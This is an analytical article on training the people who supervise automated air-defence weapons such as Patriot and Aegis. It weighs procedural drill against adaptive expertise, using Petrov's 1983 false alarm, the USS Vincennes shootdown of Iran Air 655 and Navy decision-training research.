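# Adaptive expertise and procedural drill in training supervisors of automated weapons

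## What a supervisor of an automated weapon has to know and do

An automated air-defence weapon uses radar and a computer to find objects in the sky, classify them, and then either recommend a shot or fire without waiting for an order. The best-known examples are the US Army's Patriot, a ground-based missile system, and the US Navy's Aegis, the combat system of its cruisers and destroyers. The people at their consoles watch what the computer does and are supposed to stop it when it is wrong. They seldom aim or guide anything themselves.

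Supervising an automated weapon is hard, and failures have killed people. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 Patriot units in the Iraq war destroyed a British and an American aircraft that the system had misclassified as missiles. Such losses set off a long argument about training. One side favours procedural drill, in which a crew practises a fixed sequence of actions until it can perform them quickly and without deliberation. The other favours adaptive expertise, the ability to recognise that a problem is unfamiliar and work out a response from an understanding of the system. Both take time and people that armed forces are short of, and a crew may not be able to acquire adaptive expertise without much drill first.

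### One track, from detection to launch

Engineers use the term supervisory control for work in which a computer runs a process and a person monitors it, directs it and can override it. *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army Research Laboratory report (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), traces the idea to the engineer Thomas Sheridan and to space flight. A controller on Earth cannot steer a distant spacecraft moment by moment, because signals take minutes or hours to arrive. Sheridan's solution was to have an onboard computer make the fast decisions and people on the ground set the goals. In air defence the delay comes from the people, who cannot think fast enough to keep up with the targets.

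Suppose an aircraft flies towards a site that a missile battery defends. The radar detects it and the computer opens a track, a running record of its position, height, speed and heading. The computer uses this record to assign a class, such as aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile (a missile that homes in on radars). The battery also sends out an electronic query, to which a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply. At this stage the crew can check whether the height and speed on the display fit the assigned class, and they can call another unit or their headquarters. These checks do not stop the engagement, but the crew will need what they learn to decide later whether to stop it.

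The computer then treats the track as a target, and whether it can fire without an operator's order depends on the mode that the crew or its commanders chose earlier. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator orders the shot, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator intervenes. Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation runs from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the operator. Semi-automatic operation is roughly the fifth step, where the computer acts if the operator approves, and automatic operation the sixth, where the operator has a limited time to veto. Hawley and colleagues report that Patriot engaged ballistic missiles in automatic mode, with operators monitoring, in both Gulf wars.

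The crew has one more chance to intervene after launch, and it lasts seconds. In American air-defence usage, an order to hold fire also covers missiles already in the air, which the crew must keep from hitting the target if the system allows it. Choosing the mode is also an intervention, arguably the most important one, though the crew does it before the track exists.

The middle of this sequence is difficult because the evidence about a track is often ambiguous. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, describe a warship's air-defence team, who would use about twelve variables to identify a contact and infer its intent if they had all the data. Two or three of them alone give little certainty. The team will generally not regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat and will worry more about one below 10,000, but many aircraft fly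 in between. A low-flying aircraft that slows down may be taking better aim, or its pilot may have an ordinary reason. A pilot who ignores radio warnings may be hostile, or may have no radio that can receive them. The team usually has several contacts to judge at once, each with up to a dozen items of data that change as it moves.

### Why watching is harder than it sounds

Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, describe a "Catch-22" in all supervisory control. Designers automate a job because the system does it better than a person, then leave a person to notice when the system does it badly. That person has to know what the system should do in the case at hand, which may take more expertise than doing the job by hand did.

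The supervisor of an automated weapon has to trust the system nearly all the time and still recognize when it is wrong. This is hard partly because, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people struggle to keep watching a display on which little happens. Supervisors are also prone to automation bias, which means accepting the machine's output without checking it against other available information. Even a diligent operator can fall into this, because checking a system that has been right for as long as anyone remembers looks like wasted effort, and on most days it is. Hawley and colleagues cite a result that makes the problem worse, which is that the more reliable the automation is, the more harm it does when it fails. Blanket suspicion is no remedy, because trust recovers slowly after a failure, and a crew that overrides a sound system can let a real missile through.

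### The case for drill

The U.S. Army's *FM 7-0, Training* (2021) defines a battle drill as a collective action in which soldiers and their leaders take in what is happening, decide quickly and act, all "without a deliberate decision-making process". This definition leaves room for decisions but not for weighing alternatives. A crew drill is narrower. It covers the actions that a crew must perform to use a weapon or a piece of equipment, as a trained response to a cue such as an order or a change in the equipment's status, and it needs very little direction from a leader.

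The plainest argument for drill is speed. In the chemical attack drill described in *How well do you know the Army's 14 battle drills?* (Skovlund, 2024), a soldier has nine seconds to put on a protective mask, or fifteen if the mask has a hood. Someone who stops to consider whether the gas is real may not get the mask on in time. Drill also makes a crew more reliable, because when everyone does the task the same way every time, each member knows what the others are about to do and a replacement can step in without disrupting the sequence. Skovlund also presents the drills as processes that soldiers can default to under extreme stress. That claim comes from military experience, not experiment, but the experience is long enough to take seriously.

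Much of a console operator's work suits drill well because it consists of fixed actions, such as changing the mode, reading a track's height and speed, passing a report and giving the order to hold fire. Correctly concluding that the computer is wrong is no use if the supervisor then has to hunt for the right control.

Every drill begins with a cue, and in a supervised weapon the cue often comes from the machine itself. The display shows a missile, and the crew responds as drilled. If the classification is false, a better-drilled crew will act on the machine's mistake faster. Defenders of drill can reasonably reply that the drill can include a check. A crew can rehearse comparing speed, height and transponder reply before every shot until it would feel wrong to leave the comparison out. This should work against errors that somebody foresaw when writing the check, but it is less clear how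 well it would work against others. Army doctrine also requires more than repetition. The same manual sets a standard above ordinary proficiency, task mastery, which requires soldiers to understand a task's underlying principles and to perform it under difficult and changing conditions.

### Two kinds of expert

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen sorted the work of people who control complex systems into three levels, which Hawley and colleagues apply to air defence. Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly and without conscious control, like entering commands at a familiar console. Rule-based behaviour follows a rule that the operator worked out earlier or learned from someone else, such as how to respond when a track behaves in a certain way. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no rule fits and the operator has to reason towards a goal. Rule-based behaviour can become skill-based with practice,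 so an experienced operator may do automatically what a novice does by consciously following a rule.

Automation takes over most of the skill-based work and much of the rule-based work, and the operator does the rest. Drill is best at teaching skill- and rule-based behaviour, so it prepares operators least for the work that remains. A supervisor still needs skill as well as judgement, because recognising that a track is not what the display shows may be knowledge-based, but acting on that judgement in the ten seconds that remain is a matter of skill.

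The psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki named the two sorts of competence routine and adaptive expertise. *Two Courses of Expertise* (Hatano and Inagaki, 1984), a paper about how children and adults learn that shares its title with a 1986 book chapter by the same pair, describes routine experts as outstanding in speed, accuracy and automaticity but lacking flexibility when they meet a new problem. Adaptive experts also perform the procedure efficiently, and they understand why it works. Hatano and Inagaki propose testing that understanding by whether people can explain the principle, judge whether an altered version of the procedure is appropriate, or change the procedure themselves when conditions change. Conceptual knowledge makes this possible. One form of it is the mental model, a person's internal picture of how a system works, which they can use to predict what the system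 will do in a situation they have never met.

Their example is gardening. A farmer who grows rice outdoors faces different weather and plant diseases every year, has to keep adjusting, and gradually learns how the plant works. An amateur who raises flowers in a greenhouse with automatic temperature and humidity control can repeat the prescribed steps for years, get good flowers, and learn almost nothing about them. The amateur has a kind of expertise, but it depends on the greenhouse continuing to work.

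Hatano and Inagaki tentatively propose that practice is more likely to lead to understanding when the task varies naturally, when learners are free to experiment because little depends on the result, and when the people around them value knowing why. Air-defence crews meet all three conditions poorly. Automation removes variation from the operator's job. Nobody experiments with a live missile, and certification tests reward the safe, conventional answer. In an experiment that Hatano and Inagaki report, college students who expected their translation of a letter to be evaluated spent longer looking up words than other students but did less with the passages that required inference. The third condition is hard to meet because military culture, for good reasons, prizes promptness.

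Routine expertise is more valuable than this contrast suggests. Hatano and Inagaki found that children who took abacus lessons made fewer systematic errors in written arithmetic, even though they understood the principles no better. The best abacus operators could reproduce fifteen digits forwards or backwards by picturing an abacus, though their memory for letters stayed ordinary. Heavy practice also frees attention that a person can use to ask why, but people may not use it that way. In 1985 and 1986 Hatano followed up the theory among people who operated the abacus, reared animals or played the piano. According to the summary in KAKEN, Japan's database of research grants, expertise in these fields seldom produced conceptual knowledge, contrary to the prediction. If that holds for missile crews, more drill will not turn routine experts into adaptive ones unless something else in the training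 makes them think about the system.

### Deciding by recognition

Neither kind of expert decides by comparing options. The textbook method of listing the alternatives, scoring each against weighted criteria and picking the best takes far too long with an aircraft inbound. In the 1980s researchers began to study how experienced people decide in real settings, under time pressure and uncertainty, a field that became known as naturalistic decision-making. *Naturalistic Decision Making* (Klein, 2008) describes the field's best-known product, the recognition-primed decision model, which Gary Klein and his colleagues based on interviews with fire commanders.

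Hawley and Mares adapt the model for missile crews. The tactical situation provides cues, such as a track at 14,000 feet, climbing steadily on a known civil route. From these cues an expert recognises a pattern, here an airliner leaving an airport. The pattern brings to mind an action script, which is what the expert did last time, in this case to keep watching and hold fire. The expert then checks the script by mental simulation, using a mental model to imagine how it would play out. If the track is an airliner, it will keep climbing, and if it is not, there will still be time to shoot when it turns. If the action would work, the expert carries it out. If not, the expert adjusts it or moves on to the next most typical action. The expert takes the first workable action and does not look for the best one.

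Klein insists on the simulation step because the first pattern match is sometimes wrong. Matching patterns without simulation would be too risky, and analysing everything would be too slow. In the model, recognising a pattern also leads the decision-maker to expect certain things, and when events violate those expectations, the decision-maker is supposed to go back, gather more information and reassess. This is probably the most useful part for a supervisor of automation, because the computer's classification also implies how a track should behave. A ballistic missile should fall in a certain way at a certain speed, and a track that behaves differently is evidence against the label.

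The supervisor needs two mental models, one of the objects in the air and one of the software that classifies them. A fire commander, by contrast, has no computer between him and the fire. A Patriot operator who knows aircraft thoroughly but has no idea how the software classifies them can see that something is odd and still assume that the computer is right. Hawley and Mares summarize the psychologist Donald Norman as saying that people without a good model do as they are told without really knowing why, and manage until something goes wrong.

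The evidence for the model is respectable but not conclusive. Klein reports that recognition accounted for roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the decisions in his studies, and that other researchers replicated the finding. These figures came from in-depth interviews about past incidents, so they depend on people's memory of how they decided. A different kind of test found that the first moves chess players thought of were much better than chance. Unlike a weapon supervisor, though, a chess player never has to act on false information about the position.

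### Petrov's alarm

The most often told story of a human catching a machine's error concerns a warning system, not a weapon. In 1983, Soviet satellites watched for launches of American nuclear missiles. The bunker that received their data had no means of firing anything. The duty officer's job was to tell his superiors whether an alarm was genuine, and people far above him would decide whether to retaliate.

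Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet missile-warning centre. The computer reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and no missiles came. The later explanation was that the satellites' sensors had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket exhaust.

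Petrov was an engineer by training, and he did not altogether trust the satellite system, which he knew was new. He told David Hoffman, for the 1999 *Washington Post* article *I Had a Funny Feeling in My Gut*, that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He told Pavel Aksenov, for the BBC's *The Man Who May Have Saved the World* (2013), that the alert had been suspiciously strong and clear, given the 28 or 29 levels of checking that the data had to pass. Other operators told him that they saw no missiles, though the protocol put the computer's reading first. In Klein's terms, Petrov recognised that the situation did not fit, because he expected an enemy to launch more missiles and did not expect the data to pass the checks so smoothly. He needed a mental model of the system to see that the smooth passage was suspicious.

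The case seems to support the advocates of adaptive expertise, and Petrov thought so too, but the only evidence for why he disbelieved the alarm is his own account. A senior Soviet commander confirmed in the 1990s that the alarm happened. Petrov had not kept up the log during it (his superiors reprimanded him for this), so no record of his reasoning survives from that night. He gave these interviews sixteen and thirty years later, knowing how the event had ended, and his emphasis changed from one telling to another. He told Aksenov that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders, and he believed that any of them would have passed the alarm up the chain, but nobody can check that belief. He also admitted to Aksenov that he had never been certain, and put the odds at about even. Petrov is famous because he was right, and the case of an officer who dismissed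 a genuine warning on the same grounds would be an argument for drill.

### When recognition deserves trust

Klein helped write the main objection to relying on recognition. He was known for showing how well experts' intuition works, and Daniel Kahneman for showing how badly intuition can go wrong, but they largely agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). They concluded that intuition is reliable only where the environment is regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and where people have been able to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Fire commanders meet both conditions, unlike stock pickers. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions are met.

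Air defence partly meets the first condition. Aircraft obey physics, airliners keep to routes and ballistic missiles fall in predictable arcs. But an enemy pilot may try to look harmless, and the ordinary cues overlap in the way that Hutchins and colleagues describe. The machine's errors may be entirely regular, with the same combination of inputs causing the same error in the same software each time, yet no operator will have learned the pattern, because that combination rarely occurs.

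Supervisors get little feedback from real engagements. US Patriot units carried out eleven engagements in the main combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and Hawley and Mares count the other two as the friendly-fire losses. With so few engagements across the whole force, most operators go through a career without one. They do get plenty of experience with normal traffic, which is useful for learning what normal looks like, but they also learn from it to trust the computer.

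Simulators are the obvious way to make up the shortage. According to the U.S. Army manual, they allow unlimited repetitions, and the U.S. Army's *Training fact sheet* on battle tasks recommends virtual training for both drills and decision-making because units can reset and repeat an exercise. Simulators can also provide feedback that supervisors don't get in combat, because the scenario's writer knows what each track really was and an instructor can immediately explain why a decision was wrong. For errors that engineers already understand, simulator training could satisfy both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions.

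Simulators cannot prepare a crew for every fault. Hawley and colleagues point out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and that engineers may not know how the system would behave in a predictable fault that has never occurred. Simulators also present problems more often than real operations do. Trainees expect something to happen, and it usually does, while an operator at a real console may have watched the computer be right for months. Practice on simulated errors can teach a crew what a known misclassification looks like. When they face one that no scenario writer has thought of, they have to rely on their understanding of how the machine arrives at its labels, and on checks they have rehearsed so thoroughly that they make them even when nothing seems wrong.

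## The USS Vincennes shootdown and the Navy's decision training

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner with about 290 people on board took off from Bandar Abbas, on the Iranian coast, bound for Dubai. Seven minutes later the Vincennes destroyed it with two missiles. The ship's computer had accurate data on the airliner throughout, but the crew acted on what they told one another instead, so the shootdown was not a case of a crew trusting its computer too much.

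The main source is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team took testimony from the crews of the ships involved, and analysts at a naval laboratory in Virginia used the cruiser's tapes to recover what the radar measured and which buttons most console operators pressed. They could not recover the console actions of the captain and his two closest advisers, so the record of what those three did depends on testimony.

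### Seven minutes

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Bandar Abbas served both airlines and the Iranian air force, which had recently moved F-14 fighters there. In April, Iranian fighters had taken off from the airfield during a sea battle with the US Navy, and American commanders had warned their ships of trouble over the 4 July weekend. On the morning of the shootdown, the Vincennes was turning hard at 30 knots to keep its one working gun on the boats. Books and loose equipment were falling off the desks in the combat information centre, the room where a warship's crew reads its sensors and directs its weapons.

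Iran Air 655, an Airbus A300, took off at 06:47 GMT, 27 minutes late. The cruiser's radar detected it within the minute at 47 nautical miles, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". The radar could not show the crew the aircraft's size. Its transponder answered the ship's electronic query with the code 6760 in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use. It never replied in Mode II, which is for military aircraft. The identification supervisor looked at the airline timetable at his console. Meanwhile, the aircraft climbed steadily towards the ship along a recognised airway, three or four miles from the centre line.

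The table sets the ship's recordings beside what the crew said, either at the time or in testimony afterwards.

| Time (GMT) | The ship's recordings | The crew's reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| 06:50 | 34 nautical miles, 6,160 feet, Mode III only | The identification supervisor announces a Mode II reply and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its task force commander of an inbound F-14; one officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
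| 06:52 | 22 miles, 9,200 feet, climbing | One operator recalls that it began to descend between 25 and 20 miles |
| 06:53 | 14 miles, 12,000 feet, 382 knots | The tactical information coordinator reports falling altitude |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, 385 knots; the first missile leaves | Several operators recall 6,000 to 8,000 feet; one recalls 445 knots and a descent |

Captain Will Rogers learned of the possible threat about three minutes and forty seconds before he decided to fire. For most of that time he was attending to the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate danger. He had told his commander that he meant to engage at 20 miles, but he held off when the aircraft reached that range because the ship's receivers had picked up no radar emissions confirming it was a fighter. The crew pointed a fire-control radar at it instead. A fighter pilot may have equipment that detects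 this and may turn away, but airliners normally don't carry such equipment, so the lack of a reaction didn't show whether the aircraft was a fighter.

The ship also sent repeated radio warnings on a military and a civil distress frequency. The warnings did not clearly identify the aircraft they were meant for, and the airliner's pilot, who was climbing out and talking to air traffic controllers, was probably not listening. When the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track data to the rest of the room, began to report that it was descending. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after these reports began. He had waited until the aircraft was about 10 miles away, close to the last point at which he thought he could defend the ship.

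### Correct data and a wrong report

The airliner's misidentification as an F-14 seems to have begun with a control that an operator had to move by hand. The identification supervisor queried aircraft with a separate unit that accepted replies only from a distance he set. He selected the airliner as it left the airfield and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The selection mark followed the aircraft, but the distance setting stayed on Bandar Abbas. The investigators concluded that he credited the airliner with a Mode II reply from another source, possibly a military aircraft on the ground. Atmospheric conditions that day bent radio waves along the sea surface and carried them unusually far. The reply carried the code 1100, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. The main computer, which attaches each reply to a track, never held a Mode II reply for the airliner.

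The altitude reports are harder to explain, because the tactical information coordinator's own readout would have shown a steady climb. Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for an opinion, and they suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that a person convinced of a story may unconsciously distort or reject data that do not fit it. The investigators also thought the coordinator might have called out only the range, which was falling, while his listeners took the numbers for altitude, or that he might have misread his display and swapped the two figures. Three other crew members supported his account, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unclear whether they had reached that view independently.

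The crew's recollections then made the record less accurate, and anyone relying on them alone would have concluded that the aircraft was attacking. One supervisor remembered it at 7,800 feet and six miles away. The aircraft was at that height 33 seconds after the first missile struck it, as it fell towards the sea. The ship's report of the engagement gave the same figure. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and more than 500 miles an hour.

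The Vincennes shootdown does not count as an automation error if the term means a wrong classification, recommendation or action by the machine, or its failure to act when it should. A crew member attached the F-14 label to the track on the large displays that the captain watched. Crowe pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type.

The design of the equipment did contribute to the crew's errors. The listening window did not follow the selected aircraft, and the large displays could not show altitude, so a captain relying on them and on spoken reports could not see an aircraft's height. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look at changing both. The airliner's track number also changed early in the flight, from 4474 to 4131. At 06:52 an operator briefly called up 4474 and got a different aircraft, 110 miles away. The investigators found no crossing of tracks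 on the data link between the ships, although the change of number makes a mix-up easy to imagine.

Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information. This is almost the opposite of automation bias. The case shows how a crew that expects an attack can misreport a correct display, and how fast the error spreads once people rely on each other's reports instead of looking at the display. Because the machine made no error, the case cannot show which kind of training would have helped the crew catch one. Blanket suspicion of the machine would not have helped Iran Air 655 and could make a similar mistake more likely.

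Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude report mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought that the adviser's last warning of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive. The aircraft had left an airfield that the military used, was heading for the ship during a battle, and had not answered warnings, so it would have been a possible threat even if it was climbing. If Crowe was right, a crew trained to read every display perfectly might still have shot down the airliner. Fogarty's opinions lean toward Crist's view, since he called altitude one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft has no hostile intent. Rogers testified that altitude was one piece of information among many, and nobody can now determine how much it influenced his decision.

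### The same aircraft from USS Sides

The frigate USS Sides, which did not have Aegis, was about 18 miles from the cruiser and watched the same aircraft. Its operators recalled a Mode III code in the 6700s and a rising altitude, which they put at 5,000 feet at 06:50, 7,000 feet a minute later and about 11,000 feet at 06:53. By 06:51 the Vincennes had announced that it was an F-14. After that, one man aboard the Sides challenged the aircraft, read its code and height, and judged it to be a "Haj flight", the crews' name for the regular Iran Air service. He and a colleague said they had told the tactical action officer, who runs the battle for the captain, but that officer did not remember hearing it. Another witness described growing excitement and yelling in the room about a commercial aircraft.

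The captain of the Sides decided that the aircraft was no threat. He considered how far from his ship it would pass, its lack of radar emissions, what an F-14 could do against a ship and what earlier flights had done. He noted that it was at 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol aircraft to the west.

The frigate's crew read the aircraft correctly, but the investigators did not compare the two crews' training, and differences in the ships' circumstances probably matter more. The airliner was closing on the cruiser but crossing the frigate's path. The Sides was not firing at gunboats, and nobody aboard had made the original F-14 identification, so nobody had a claim to defend. The comparison does show that the evidence was good enough to read correctly. The frigate's crew had the same few minutes and had heard the F-14 report, and they saw a climbing aircraft with an ordinary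 civil code.

Both captains also knew that the aircraft was emitting no radar signal that would mark it as a fighter. The captain of the Sides took this as evidence that it was not an F-14. Rogers held fire at 20 miles because of it, but he also knew that F-14s can fly with their radars off. That was a sensible explanation, and it let him keep believing the aircraft was an F-14. The recognition-primed decision model requires experts to notice when events violate their expectations. A rich mental model gives them more ways to notice, but also more ways to explain the violation away.

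### What the crew had practised

The Navy rated the Vincennes in its highest readiness category for both personnel and training. Before and during the voyage to the Gulf, the crew practised against simulated attacks by aircraft, fast boats and Silkworm anti-ship missiles. They also fired two missiles successfully and completed three exercises on the rules of engagement. In an exercise off the Philippines on 9 May, they had to pick out attackers among other military aircraft and the normal air traffic around a large air base. But because the Navy sent the ship early, they missed two Middle East exercises at Pacific ranges that usually precede such a deployment. The officer coordinating the ship's air defence that day had not finished the formal qualification for that post. Rogers had rearranged his team so that his most trusted air-warfare officer sat beside him. That officer had to advise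 him and talk to the task force by radio at the same time.

Much in this record can be used to argue for drill. An operator did not move a control when he should have. The crew knew the standard wording for messages on the internal voice circuits but did not always use it, and the circuits were so busy that people struggled to get information across. The air-warfare adviser, who had served aboard for five years, passed on reports of a descent without looking at the readout in front of him. He later said he had "no reason to doubt them". A rehearsed check of the altitude before he repeated the reports to the captain would have taken a second or two. Crowe asked for something close to this when he wrote that a senior air-warfare officer should confirm or deny important reports, especially as the captain comes close to firing.

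The case for deeper understanding rests largely on the identification supervisor. His unit worked as designed. He needed to know that its window stayed in place while the aircraft moved, so a reply might have come from another aircraft. A person can learn which buttons to press to query a track without learning this. An operator who understood it could have seen that a single Mode II reply, never repeated, deserved little trust. Fogarty asked the Navy to review how it taught Aegis operators to use the identification equipment, including the strengths and weaknesses of its modes.

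Experience in the Gulf had also given crews reason to expect that an aircraft they challenged would be military. In the month before the shootdown, American ships there issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to commercial ones. To counter this expectation, Fogarty's main training recommendation called for ships to train for dense civil traffic in a war zone, with a standard fleet-wide scheme for identifying aircraft. He suggested that some target drones in live missile exercises fly like airliners, with the proper codes, close to simulated attackers, or that the aircraft that normally simulate the enemy act as airliners. The proposal combines drill with surprise, since the identification scheme is a procedure and the disguised drones test whether crews apply it when they expect an attack.

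Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci announced measures that had less to do with training. He promised to change the devices that display information about approaching targets and to test Aegis operators psychologically to ensure they were ready for combat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

### How Aegis officers size up a contact

The Navy still needed to know how its officers made such decisions when things went normally. Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993), in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, studied anti-air warfare officers on Aegis cruisers. They used the Critical Decision method, in which an experienced person recounts a real incident to an interviewer. The interviewer goes back over the account to establish the sequence of events, then asks, for each point where the person made a judgement, what they noticed, what it meant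 to them and what else they considered.

The researchers interviewed 31 people about 14 incidents and identified 183 decisions. Of these, 103 (56 per cent) were about assessing the situation, or working out what a contact was and what it intended. The other main task was choosing what to do. *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments* (Kaempf, Klein and colleagues, 1996) brought this line of research, which clearly grew out of Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model, into the human-factors literature.

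Kaempf and colleagues divided situation assessment into two strategies. In feature matching, officers compare what they observe with events they have met before, much like the pattern recognition in Klein's model. This strategy accounted for 87 per cent of the pieces of information officers handled during assessment. In story generation, which accounted for 12 per cent, officers have no good match and build an explanation for the unusual combination of facts.

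Feature matching also fairly describes how the Vincennes crew went wrong. An aircraft from Bandar Abbas, a code associated with F-14s, a direct approach and silence on the radio together matched a threat that the crew had good reason to expect. One officer called out that it might be an airliner, which was another explanation of the same facts. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him, but the assessment did not change.

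Supporters of drill can cite the 87 per cent figure, because repeated practice on many contacts is a good way to build a store of patterns. Supporters of adaptive expertise can reply that the fatal errors occur in the remaining cases. The figures cannot settle this, because they measure how often officers used each strategy, not how often it led to the right answer. Like Klein's figures, they also depend on people's memories of how they decided, which the Vincennes testimony gives good reason to treat with care. The interviews also did not test what officers would have done if the computer had given them a false picture.

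### Tactical Decision Making Under Stress

A congressional inquiry into the shootdown concluded that stress from the gun battle might have harmed the crew's decisions and that scientists knew too little about such effects. The Office of Naval Research responded with a programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), to study commanders' decisions and find ways to protect those decisions from stress. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) describes the programme's early laboratory work, which included pilot sessions with ten teams.

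The laboratory linked six computers to imitate stations in an Aegis combat information centre. Each session lasted three and a half to four hours. It began with an hour and a half of introduction, including about an hour of console training, followed by a practice scenario and three test scenarios. The scenarios were set in the Persian Gulf, where a ship may have 120 to 180 ordinary aircraft and vessels around it at any time. One or more contacts of uncertain nationality and intent would approach and ignore warnings, and the team had to decide how to respond. The aircraft eventually flew away, as most do in real encounters. The researchers therefore could not score a team on whether it had been right to shoot, so they looked at how it reached its decisions.

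This was a form of scenario-based training, though the researchers used it for measurement. In such training, the Navy writes events that call for particular skills into an exercise, has an expert watch how the team handles them, and gives the team feedback afterwards. In the laboratory, an expert wrote up each team's performance, and Hutchins and Kowalski counted the errors from those reports.

They counted 148 errors. The most common was losing the overall tactical picture, which happened 33 times, 18 of them in a single scenario. Team members failed to act on messages from each other 21 times. Teams were slow to detect or respond to a contact of interest 15 times, and failed to verify a reported track 6 times. In one scenario, people repeatedly used the number of a neutral aircraft when they meant one that the team had declared hostile. These were mostly failures in routine work, and practice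 would probably reduce them. Some came from the artificial set-up, since teams improved from one scenario to the next as they got used to the consoles.

Only one team changed the ship's course to see whether the unknown aircraft would change course too, which would have been strong evidence that the pilot was heading for the ship. A few used their fire-control radar, but mostly as a step towards shooting rather than to provoke a revealing reaction. Most teams left several such options untried. Hutchins and Kowalski were reluctant to mark teams down for not changing course, because no procedure required it. Thinking of an action that the procedure leaves out is a reasonable sign of adaptive expertise, but an assessor with a checklist will miss it.

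The programme also produced a course in which Marvin Cohen, Jared Freeman and their colleagues taught officers to criticise their first assessment of a contact. A trainee builds a complete story around the assessment, including what the aircraft must have done earlier and should do next if the story is true. The trainee then looks for conflicting evidence, examines the assumptions needed to explain it away, and plans for the possibility of being wrong. In one exercise, the instructor says that an infallible crystal ball has shown the assessment to be false, and the trainee must explain how that could be. Trainees also learn to judge whether they have time to do this. A crew using this method on the Vincennes would have asked how many assumptions they needed to keep believing the aircraft was an F-14 by the time it was 20 miles away. They would have had to explain its silent radar, its slow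 climb and a military code that appeared once.

Daniel Serfaty, Elliot Entin and Joan Johnston's team adaptation and coordination training addressed the team as a whole. It taught members to recognise signs of stress in one another and to change how they shared information when the pressure rose. Members learned to send what a colleague would need before the colleague asked, and in one version the leader gave short, regular summaries so that everyone had the same picture of the situation. The tactical information coordinator on the Vincennes was doing something similar when he called out updates in every gap on the voice circuit. His updates were wrong, and the more he volunteered them, the more they shaped the team's shared picture. Teams that share information efficiently also need someone to check reports against the instrument, because false reports spread as easily as true ones.

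Both groups reported gains over untrained officers or teams in simulated air defence. The gains were in reasoning about ambiguous contacts and coordinating under load, which are different skills from noticing that the equipment is wrong. Hutchins and Kowalski varied workload and ambiguity in their pilot sessions, but the ambiguity came from the aircraft's origin and intent. Their simulator could also weaken the input from selected sensors, which leaves a crew with less information, but a misclassified track gives the crew false information that appears certain. People who handle missing information well may still accept a false label, because nothing appears to be missing. The critical-thinking course seems more likely to carry over to such errors, since the habit of asking what would have to be true if an assessment were wrong could apply to a computer's label as well as a colleague's. Confirming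 this inference would require a test with a false display.

### What the Navy is supposed to have concluded

Hawley and Mares presented the Navy's response as a model for missile crews. They wrote that the Navy had concluded, after more than ten years of research, that situation awareness is the main factor behind good decisions in battle command, that Aegis training must develop adaptive decision-making, and that shipboard training must address teams as well as individuals. They cite no Navy publication for these conclusions in that passage.

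The claim about situation awareness has the most obvious support, since assessment made up more than half of the decisions that Kaempf and colleagues recorded. But this shows where officers put their effort, not that better awareness leads to better decisions. At a symposium that the Navy hosted in 1997, Valerie Gawron of the Calspan SRL Corporation warned that performance, workload and situation awareness do not always change together. In her paper in the *Proceedings for The Second Annual Symposium and Exhibition on Situational Awareness* (1997), she noted that designers had expected new systems to increase effectiveness by improving awareness, but that this had not always happened.

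Hawley and Mares add that situation awareness depends on deep technical and tactical expertise, and that good equipment therefore cannot make up for marginal operators. The identification supervisor's mistake fits this claim well, but the air-warfare adviser's does not, because he was the ship's most trusted officer in air warfare and erred by not glancing at a readout.

The ambiguous scenarios and the critical-thinking course show that the Navy's researchers wanted officers to cope with problems outside the routine, and Fogarty's disguised drones would have served the same purpose. But the laboratory sessions that Hutchins and Kowalski describe were preparation for a decision aid, not a course. They planned to program the aid with the actions a team is supposed to take against an approaching contact and have it prompt the team at the best moment for each. It would also remove unimportant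 tracks from the display. Such an aid would hand part of the drill to the computer and give the crew one more automated judgement to supervise. If the software wrongly filtered out a track, the crew might never see it. The Navy therefore pursued displays, prompts and procedures alongside training in adaptive skills, but Hawley and Mares mention only the training in their summary.

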